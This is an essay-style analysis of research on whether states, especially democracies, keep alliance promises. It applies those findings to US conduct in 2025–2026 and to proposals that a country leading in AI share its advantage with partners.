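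Nieman and Gibler do not think it is enough to add regional danger to the statistical model as another control, because danger also affects which states become democracies. They write that a state with no threatening neighbours can spend less on its army and more on economic development, and its rulers hold less concentrated power. A threatened state tends to build up its army and concentrate power. Unresolved territorial claims are the most violent source of such threats.

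They therefore modelled regime type and political environment together, using data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001, and found that the threat environment explained reliability and regime type did not. They had reported a similar result in an earlier paper. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, used a split-population model, a technique first applied in research on matters such as reoffending by former prisoners. An ordinary model assumes that every alliance runs some risk of a breach, but a split-population model allows that some run practically none. It simultaneously estimates which group an alliance probably belongs to and the risk of a breach among alliances that are exposed to one.

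In a 2019 version of the study, Gibler and Nieman divided alliances into those meant to deter an attacker, which occur in dangerous places, and those that serve other goals, which cluster in peaceful ones. The deterrent alliances, which states needed most, were particularly unreliable. Most of the overall reliability of alliances came from the peaceful group, which members were unlikely ever to invoke.

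Nieman and Gibler's results suggest that location explains the 55 per cent reduction in the risk of a breach that Leeds and Savun attributed to each democratic member. Both studies examined much the same outcome, the way alliances end, and neither measured whether allies fought when war came. Nieman and Gibler's findings therefore bear directly on the claim that democracies break fewer treaties, but only indirectly on the cases that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted.

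The finding is less conclusive than it sounds, for two reasons. Few democracies have had alliances in dangerous regions, so the data allow few comparisons between democracies and autocracies in the same circumstances. Also, only 7 per cent of the alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample, about 21, joined two democracies, so a real difference between regimes could easily go undetected.

The other weakness is that a region may be peaceful partly because its states are democracies, if Lipson was right that democracies rarely fight one another. Western Europe after 1945 could be an example. A model that attributes allies' reliability to regional peace would then understate the effect of democracy. Nieman and Gibler's approach depends on peace coming first, and historians could reasonably dispute that for several of the countries involved. American troops and fear of the Soviet Union also arrived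 in Western Europe at about the same time as stable democracy, which makes the causes harder to separate.

To Storm, an alliance that nobody attacks may have succeeded, while to Nieman and Gibler it may never have faced a threat. NATO gives some support to both views. During the Cold War it faced a large Soviet army in the middle of Germany, so forty years without an attack there are some evidence of deterrence, but the lack of an attack on Portugal over the same period is very little evidence of it.

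Nieman and Gibler think Finland and Sweden were right to seek NATO membership, because alliances deter by combining the strength of their members. But they would not trust a written promise, whether or not a democracy had signed it, and they advise NATO's eastern members to favour tangible support such as troops, training and weapons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory, but Poland still raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons.

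### The newest estimate

In November 2025, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds estimated that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked in wars, well above the half that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann had found for almost the same period.

Coding choices can produce much of a gap that size. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* presents several estimates, from different data sources and at two levels, the alliance and the individual ally. Suppose one member of an eleven-state alliance is attacked and nine of its ten partners fight for it. Coders who require every member to act will record one violated alliance, while those who count individual allies will record nine of ten promises kept.

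The choice matters most for multilateral alliances, where Chiba, Johnson and Leeds traced the low post-war rate to a few related cases. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's older list shows a similar pattern. It contains 14 cases since 1945 that involve large multilateral alliances, and the coders marked all of them as violations. Seven concern the Arab League. In the other 30 cases, allies kept six promises. Removing the large alliances therefore raises the post-war rate of kept promises only from 14 to 20 per cent, and most of the fall since 1945 remains.

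The new headline figures, like the older ones, combine democracies with other states. They also weaken any claim that rests on a modest difference between the two, because careful researchers can disagree by about 17 percentage points about how often all allies keep their word. A ten-point gap between democracies and autocracies could therefore appear or vanish with a change in the rules for counting kept promises. One of the three researchers is Leeds, who found in 2003 that democracies broke fewer promises, so their caution about definitions does not come from opponents of that finding.

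### American conduct in 2025 and 2026

Applying the same rules to the United States today means asking what it promised its treaty allies, whether an obligation came due and what it did. Some obligations have come due since the start of 2025, but the clearest examples were promises to consult.

On the night of 9 September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. Poland asked for talks under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which requires members to consult when one of them believes its security is threatened. NATO's council, on which the United States sits, met the next day. Estonia asked for talks later that month after three Russian fighters entered its airspace, and the council met again. The United States kept its promise to consult in both cases, although President Trump suggested the drones might have been a mistake. Neither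 Poland nor Estonia invoked Article 5, so no member was obliged to fight.

Thailand came closer to war in July 2025, when it fought Cambodia for five days along their border. Each accused the other of attacking first. The 1954 treaty that created SEATO still binds the United States to Thailand, although the organization closed in 1977. But an American reservation still limits the defence commitment to communist aggression and promises only consultation for any other attack. Trump told both governments he would not make trade deals with them while they fought, and they agreed to a ceasefire. Strict coders would find no defence obligation here, and in any case the fighting killed dozens of people, not hundreds.

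Data on treaty violations can miss threats against allies. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. An American attack would have counted as a violation, because Storm's list of treaties, which follows ATOP's coding, records NATO as a non-aggression pact as well as a defence pact. The United States did not attack, and in January 2026 Trump said at Davos that he would not use force. The coders would therefore record no violation, though Denmark had spent a year wondering whether its most powerful ally might attack it.

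The 2026 dispute over the Strait of Hormuz concerned what the allies owed the United States. The strait lies outside the area NATO's treaty covers, so the members that refused to help broke no promise. Trump also broke no promise when he told them to fight their own battles, because he was refusing future help that no ally had yet requested.

Two of the most important American decisions of 2025 will not appear in a dataset of alliances, because they concerned states without a defence treaty with the United States. In March the United States stopped sending weapons and intelligence to Ukraine for about a week, to press it into peace talks. In June it bombed Iran's nuclear sites during Israel's war with Iran. Ukraine's experience fits Gartzke and Gleditsch's view of a democracy's informal commitments, but Israel's again does not.

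The other evidence is words and troop numbers. On his way to NATO's summit in The Hague in June 2025, Trump told reporters that there were numerous definitions of Article 5. At the summit, members repeated their "ironclad" commitment to collective defence and agreed to raise spending on defence and related needs to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. Before the next summit, in Ankara in July 2026, AP's *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026) described it as his attempt to enforce those promises. Members were preparing to reaffirm Article 5 there, according to Euronews' *NATO to reaffirm iron-clad commitment to Article 5 at Ankara summit* (2026).

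Later that month, Euronews' *US begins review of its military presence in Europe* (2026) reported that the United States had begun reviewing its forces there. European governments feared that it might withdraw as many as 25,000 of roughly 80,000 troops. By mid-November the expected cut was about 5,000, or 6 per cent, because Washington was pleased with the allies' higher spending, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). The NATO treaty sets no number of troops, so even the larger cut would not have broken a promise. But troops are the kind of support that Nieman and Gibler tell allies to look for, and Storm suggests counting such peacetime measures as small tests of reliability. By that standard the United States remained a substantial ally in Europe, but it made clear that its presence depended on how much its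 allies spent.

Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, in Florida on 25 November, and their *Joint statement* (NATO, 2026) called the meeting outstanding. A week later a reporter asked Trump whether he would defend allies under Article 5. *Трамп не дал прямого ответа на вопрос о готовности защищать страны НАТО* (Zakharova, 2026) reports that he gave no direct answer. The article appeared on the website of Russia's state broadcaster, which has an interest in making the alliance look weak. Trump reportedly said that NATO members knew what they had to do and were now spending far more.

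Article 5 leaves open how much help an ally could demand, because it obliges each member to assist a partner under attack with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". If Russia attacked Estonia and the United States sent weapons, intelligence and a fleet but did not fight, it could plausibly argue that it had kept its promise. Under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules, this would count as a violation, as it did in the case of Taiwan in 1958.

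## 2024–2026: What the findings imply for promises to share an AI lead

Article 5 lets each NATO member decide how much help to send, but it specifies what triggers the promise. Most proposals for sharing an AI lead are vaguer. They describe one country or coalition getting far ahead and then treating everyone else generously, on terms to be decided later.

### Leading first and sharing later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of the idea in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected AI as capable as human researchers to lead about a year later to vastly superhuman systems, which would give their owner a decisive military advantage. Because he thought it would be very bad if China got there first, he wanted the United States to win the race and then share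 on its own terms. Under his plan, a few democracies would develop superintelligence together. A wider group of countries, including some non-democracies, would give up building their own in return for its peaceful benefits and a pledge that nobody would use it against them. China would get a similar offer once it could see that it was losing.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something close to this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which he called an entente. Democracies would use their control of the chip supply to gain a lead and turn it into military superiority. They would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing circle of countries that supported them, until even their worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing.

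Both men borrowed from the history of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner modelled his coalition on the Quebec Agreement, according to *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on his essay. Despite that agreement, Truman refused to give Britain plant designs less than three years later. Amodei compared his offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme Eisenhower announced in 1953 to give other countries reactors and nuclear fuel for civilian use. Neither wrote much about what would make the leader keep its promise.

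Governments have offered less. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to turn America's advantages into "an enduring global alliance" (Kerry 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*). In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy in AI. About 24 governments have signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. In June G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. These offers concern access, usually in return for money or cooperation on supply chains, and none would give a partner a fixed share of the wealth from a large lead or a vote on how to use it.

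### What Washington has granted and withdrawn

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, came closest to a general scheme for access to chips. It let eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, buy advanced chips almost freely, shut out China and other countries under arms embargoes, and limited how many nearly everyone else could buy. The limits applied to Poland and Portugal, although both belong to NATO.

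Biden left office five days later. A commentator in Security Magazine suspected that his officials wanted their ideas to outlast the handover, the same motive Mattes found behind some democracies' defence pacts. But a new administration can undo a regulation much more easily than a treaty. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the government never enforced it. The eighteen favoured countries lost little, since they had not needed licences before the rule either.

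Trump has preferred to make deals. In July 2025 he ordered what became the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and services abroad. It had drawn 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies, whose exports will get priority in government reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Applications for particular foreign deals opened on 30 November. The programme helps American sellers but makes no commitments to foreign buyers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it just to approve deals that companies would have pursued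 anyway.

The most specific commitment went to Qatar, which is effectively an absolute monarchy. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, two thirds of them for data centres run by American companies (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). A week earlier, it had imposed new licence requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thought buyers there were too likely to pass the chips on. Thailand and Brazil, unlike Qatar, have defence treaties with the United States.

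Access to models has been less secure than access to chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall, but it could not tell foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Organizations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own computer systems.

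More than a hundred American companies and agencies got Mythos back first (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. It can withdraw access again, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026).

Allies got no exemption from the original order. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. Between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had published three opinions under which remote use of software was not an export, and companies had relied on them since. By the standard of ATOP's coders, the United States broke no commitment in June, because it had never promised any ally access, although foreign users had treated their customary access as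 a commitment.

Britain, which has shared secrets with America longer than any other partner, had a similar experience that autumn. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

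Washington has promised China consultation and restraint, but it has not promised to share anything. In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power in other countries. Three days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

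### A promise that falls due every year

A defence pact may require an ally to fight once in fifty years, or never, but a commitment to share an AI lead must be met continually, so even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. A leader with a 99 per cent chance of delivering in any given year has an 82 per cent chance of delivering for twenty years without a break. At 95 per cent a year, the chance falls to 36 per cent. However, a leader that stops sharing can start again, as America did in June, whereas an army that arrives after its ally has surrendered is too late to prevent the defeat.

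Studies of how alliances end in peacetime are therefore a better guide here than counts of which allies fought. Leeds and Savun found that the risk of a breach was 55 per cent lower for each democratic member, but Nieman and Gibler attribute that advantage to peaceful surroundings, so it is only weak evidence for trusting democracies.

Leeds and Mattes's work on trade seems more relevant, since trade was the one area they studied in which democracies were no steadier than other states when leaders with new supporters took office. Selling chips abroad or subsidizing foreign medicine is more like trade than like a defence pact, because it takes something from identifiable people at home. This is moderately strong evidence against relying on democratic continuity. The Diffusion Rule fits the trade finding, since a president with different supporters abandoned the rule within four months. The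 June order and the September request don't fit it, because in both cases an administration changed its own policy.

The United States has broken a long-term sharing commitment to another democracy before. In 1963 it promised to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to a power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor that Canada had built and America had supplied with heavy water. In 1978 Congress banned nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India refused, and in 1982, with more than ten years of the agreement left, France took over as supplier. American officials could argue that India had abused the help it received, and Indian officials could answer that Tarapur itself was under inspection and that Congress had changed the terms after the agreement was made. In a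 dispute over AI, each side would probably say that the other broke the agreement first.

### When the leader no longer needs its partners

Leeds found that major powers broke more of their wartime promises than other states did. A country with a decisive lead in AI would be an extreme case of a major power, so the finding is a reason to trust its promises less. That much is fairly clear, but nobody can tell how far to extrapolate from ordinary great powers.

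Even so, alliances between a major and a minor power were less likely to end in a breach, which Leeds and Savun attribute to what the major power gets in return. If they are right, a partner's leverage matters more than whether it is a major power, and some of America's partners now have a lot of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

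Suppose that the leader loses 10 a year by sharing, and that its partners could retaliate by withholding supplies worth 30. The leader keeps sharing. Ten years later its AI systems have helped it to build substitutes, and the supplies are worth only 4 to it. It then keeps sharing only if breaking the promise would also do the government at least 6 in damage at home, through lost votes, lawsuits or trouble with the legislature. As foreign leverage shrinks, the leader's reliability comes to depend almost entirely on its domestic institutions. Lipson's argument would matter most in this situation, but no study of alliances has covered a case in which democratic institutions operated without any outside pressure.

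Dominance would also be an enormous change in power since the promise was made, and changes in power were among the strongest predictors of a breach in both Leeds's study and Leeds and Savun's. A rough calculation shows what their estimates imply. Assume that an alliance between two non-democracies whose power stays steady has a 3 per cent risk of a breach each year, which is roughly the average risk in their sample. Applying their estimates for democracy and for a shift in power gives the following chances of getting through ten years without a breach:

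- Two democracies, steady power: 94 per cent.
- Two democracies, with a shift in power: 85 per cent.
- One democracy and one non-democracy, with a shift in power: 70 per cent.
- Any pair with a shift in power, if Nieman and Gibler are right that regime makes no difference: 45 per cent.

The estimate for a shift in power covers any change of more than 10 per cent in a member's share of world power. The change under these proposals would be many times larger, so even the lowest estimate could be too high.

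A partner that signs early has more leverage over the terms than one that signs late, but there is also more time in which the leader's power may change greatly before the promise falls due. Aschenbrenner's offer to China would come late, when China was already losing and had little left to bargain with. Axios reported in July that Trump had said of AI, "we are leading everybody by a lot", so a treaty signed now would come somewhere between early and late.

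Partners can avoid part of this problem by asking for things the leader cannot take back. Chips in a data centre in Doha would keep running if the US government changed its policy, at least until they needed replacing. By contrast, Anthropic cut off foreign users the same day it was ordered to.

### What is written down, and with whom

Gartzke and Gleditsch's argument about informal promises, together with America's conduct towards Britain and Moscow, is moderate evidence that a formal agreement is safer than a private assurance. There is only weak evidence that ratification adds much, since Leeds and Savun found that it made no significant difference.

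Washington's commitments on AI are weaker than nearly all the agreements in those datasets because they consist of press releases, regulations and letters that the executive can withdraw by itself. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the June order, so other companies could not tell what would prompt a similar one. Kerry wants Congress to legislate on how the government reviews new models. A statute could protect access, as the 1958 law did for Britain, but Congress can also pass a law that cuts partners off, as the Tarapur case shows.

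Exact wording makes a breach easier to prove, since anyone could check a promise to deliver 50,000 chips by June 2028. But Chiba and colleagues' work suggests that a democracy's exact promises will also be small and conditional. Even the agreement with Qatar sets an upper limit, so the department could approve far fewer than 300,000 chips and still say it had kept its word. There is good evidence that narrow wording raises a state's measured reliability, but little evidence that it makes the state share more.

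Gaubatz's and Lipson's work suggests that democracies make more reliable commitments to each other, so Japan should trust an American sharing commitment more than China should. The evidence is only moderate because shared interests could produce the same pattern. China might do better with a promise of restraint, because allies seem to have kept promises to hold back more often than promises to fight. A commitment to keep humans in charge of major attacks also requires little sacrifice from the leader until it is tempted to attack.

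So far, American policy on AI has not followed this pattern. The June order treated Canadians and Chinese alike, and Qatar has a numbered allocation while Poland does not. Two years under one administration is too short a record to refute a theory about democracies in general, but a democratic ally cannot assume it will come first.

### Three reference classes

A government deciding whether to rely on an American promise might start from the rate at which states have kept such promises in the past. That rate depends mostly on which set of past cases it uses. The table uses the fulfilment rates from Leeds's work, her paper with Gigliotti-Labay, and Storm's list. The last column shows what would happen if a large gain in power doubled the odds of a breach. The doubling is an assumption, not an estimate.

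| Reference class | Promises kept | If the odds of a breach doubled |
|---|---|---|
| All states, 1816–1944 | 75% | 60% |
| Democracies, 1816–1991 | 34% | 20% |
| All states, 1945–2003 | 14% | 7% |

The last column exaggerates the fall a little, because some of the states behind the original rates had already grown or lost power.

Differences this large would change a government's decision. Suppose that relying on the promise is worth 100 if the leader keeps it and nothing otherwise, while building a national programme is worth 40 for certain. The government should then rely on the promise if the chance that the leader will keep it is above 40 per cent. Both figures from 1816–1944 are above that threshold, but all the later ones are below it.

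These numbers are not forecasts. The earliest period includes almost no American promises, and the post-war period includes only one serious test of the United States. The 34 per cent figure comes from an unpublished paper. Including the other states raises the rate for that period to about 52 per cent, and at that rate the same government would choose to rely on the promise. It would also rely on it at Chiba, Johnson and Leeds's estimate of about two thirds for the whole two centuries.

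A deeper problem is that every case in the table is a war. Sharing medicines or computing power kills none of the leader's soldiers, which should make the promise easier to keep than these rates suggest. But the leader has to keep sharing over time, and its partners may be unable to retaliate if it stops, which should make the promise harder to keep. Nobody has data that would show which effect is larger. The table also covers only promises that were made, and America has not yet made this one. Partners need to estimate the chance that America will make an exact commitment and then keep it. If it had a 50 per cent chance of making the commitment and a 60 per cent chance of keeping it once made, the combined chance would be 30 per cent.

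### The case for trusting a democratic leader

In the example based on Fearon's model, A and B were dividing a fixed prize of 100, so A had to give up 40 to keep its word. AI could make the prize much larger. If it grew to 1,000, A could leave B its 40 and still have 96 per cent of the total. A rich leader might then give up so little by sharing wealth or medicines that even mild disapproval at home would be enough to make it keep its promise. The argument is much weaker for shared control, because a vote on how to use a dominant military system is valuable to the partner because it constrains the leader.

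Some people in democracies will also fight for foreigners' access, whatever the balance of power abroad. After the June order, an American customer with employees in Canada sued the government, Anthropic objected in public, and officials from other G7 countries pressed the commerce secretary at dinner in Evian. The controls ended after 18 days. It is unclear which of these efforts mattered, but few companies in an autocracy would have dared to criticize such an order within hours of receiving it. Exporters have a lasting interest in foreign customers, and the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards will spread with American technology. These benefits give a leader reason to share even if it is not especially honest.

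Aschenbrenner trusts America mainly because of its institutions. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him as writing that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". His case also rests on a comparison with China, the likely alternative if some state is going to lead. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel's findings on new leaders favour America in that comparison. A Chinese promise would depend on one ruling party, with no opposition or independent court to object if it changed its mind. This argument can succeed even if American promises are only moderately reliable, so long as Chinese ones are less so.

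### The case against

Checks and balances work because a government needs the cooperation of officials, soldiers, legislators and many others, some of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace many of those people and so let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. An AI lead is supposed to let a democracy share the benefits without much sacrifice, but it could also destroy the institutions meant to enforce the promise to share. We can't test this against two centuries of American history, because no earlier technology could do the work of the people who might disobey.

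The leader could also stop sharing without a coup. A model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's network can also help someone attack it, so any withdrawal of access can be presented as a security measure, often sincerely. In June the government acted on what Anthropic described as verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and it gave the public no details. Leaders in Levendusky and Horowitz's experiments escaped most of the blame for backing down by saying that they had new information. A president who cut off foreign users could nearly always cite new information, much of it secret. The most likely kind of breach, a withdrawal of access on security grounds, would therefore probably carry the lowest audience costs.

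An ally that America disappoints today can refuse its next request, which gives Washington a reason to keep its promises. But once America has a decisive AI lead, a betrayed partner might be unable to retaliate, like the gunslinger in Fearon's example who has already been shot. Alliance data come almost entirely from states that expected to need allies again, so they may be a poor guide to this case.

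Several governments already act as if they accept at least part of this case. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said after the June order that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Kerry counts about 46 countries that have put public money into about 135 national AI projects. Many of these projects are too small to replace American models, but Britain's experience with the bomb suggests that even a costly imitation can be worth having. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force. A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and build around it where they couldn't.
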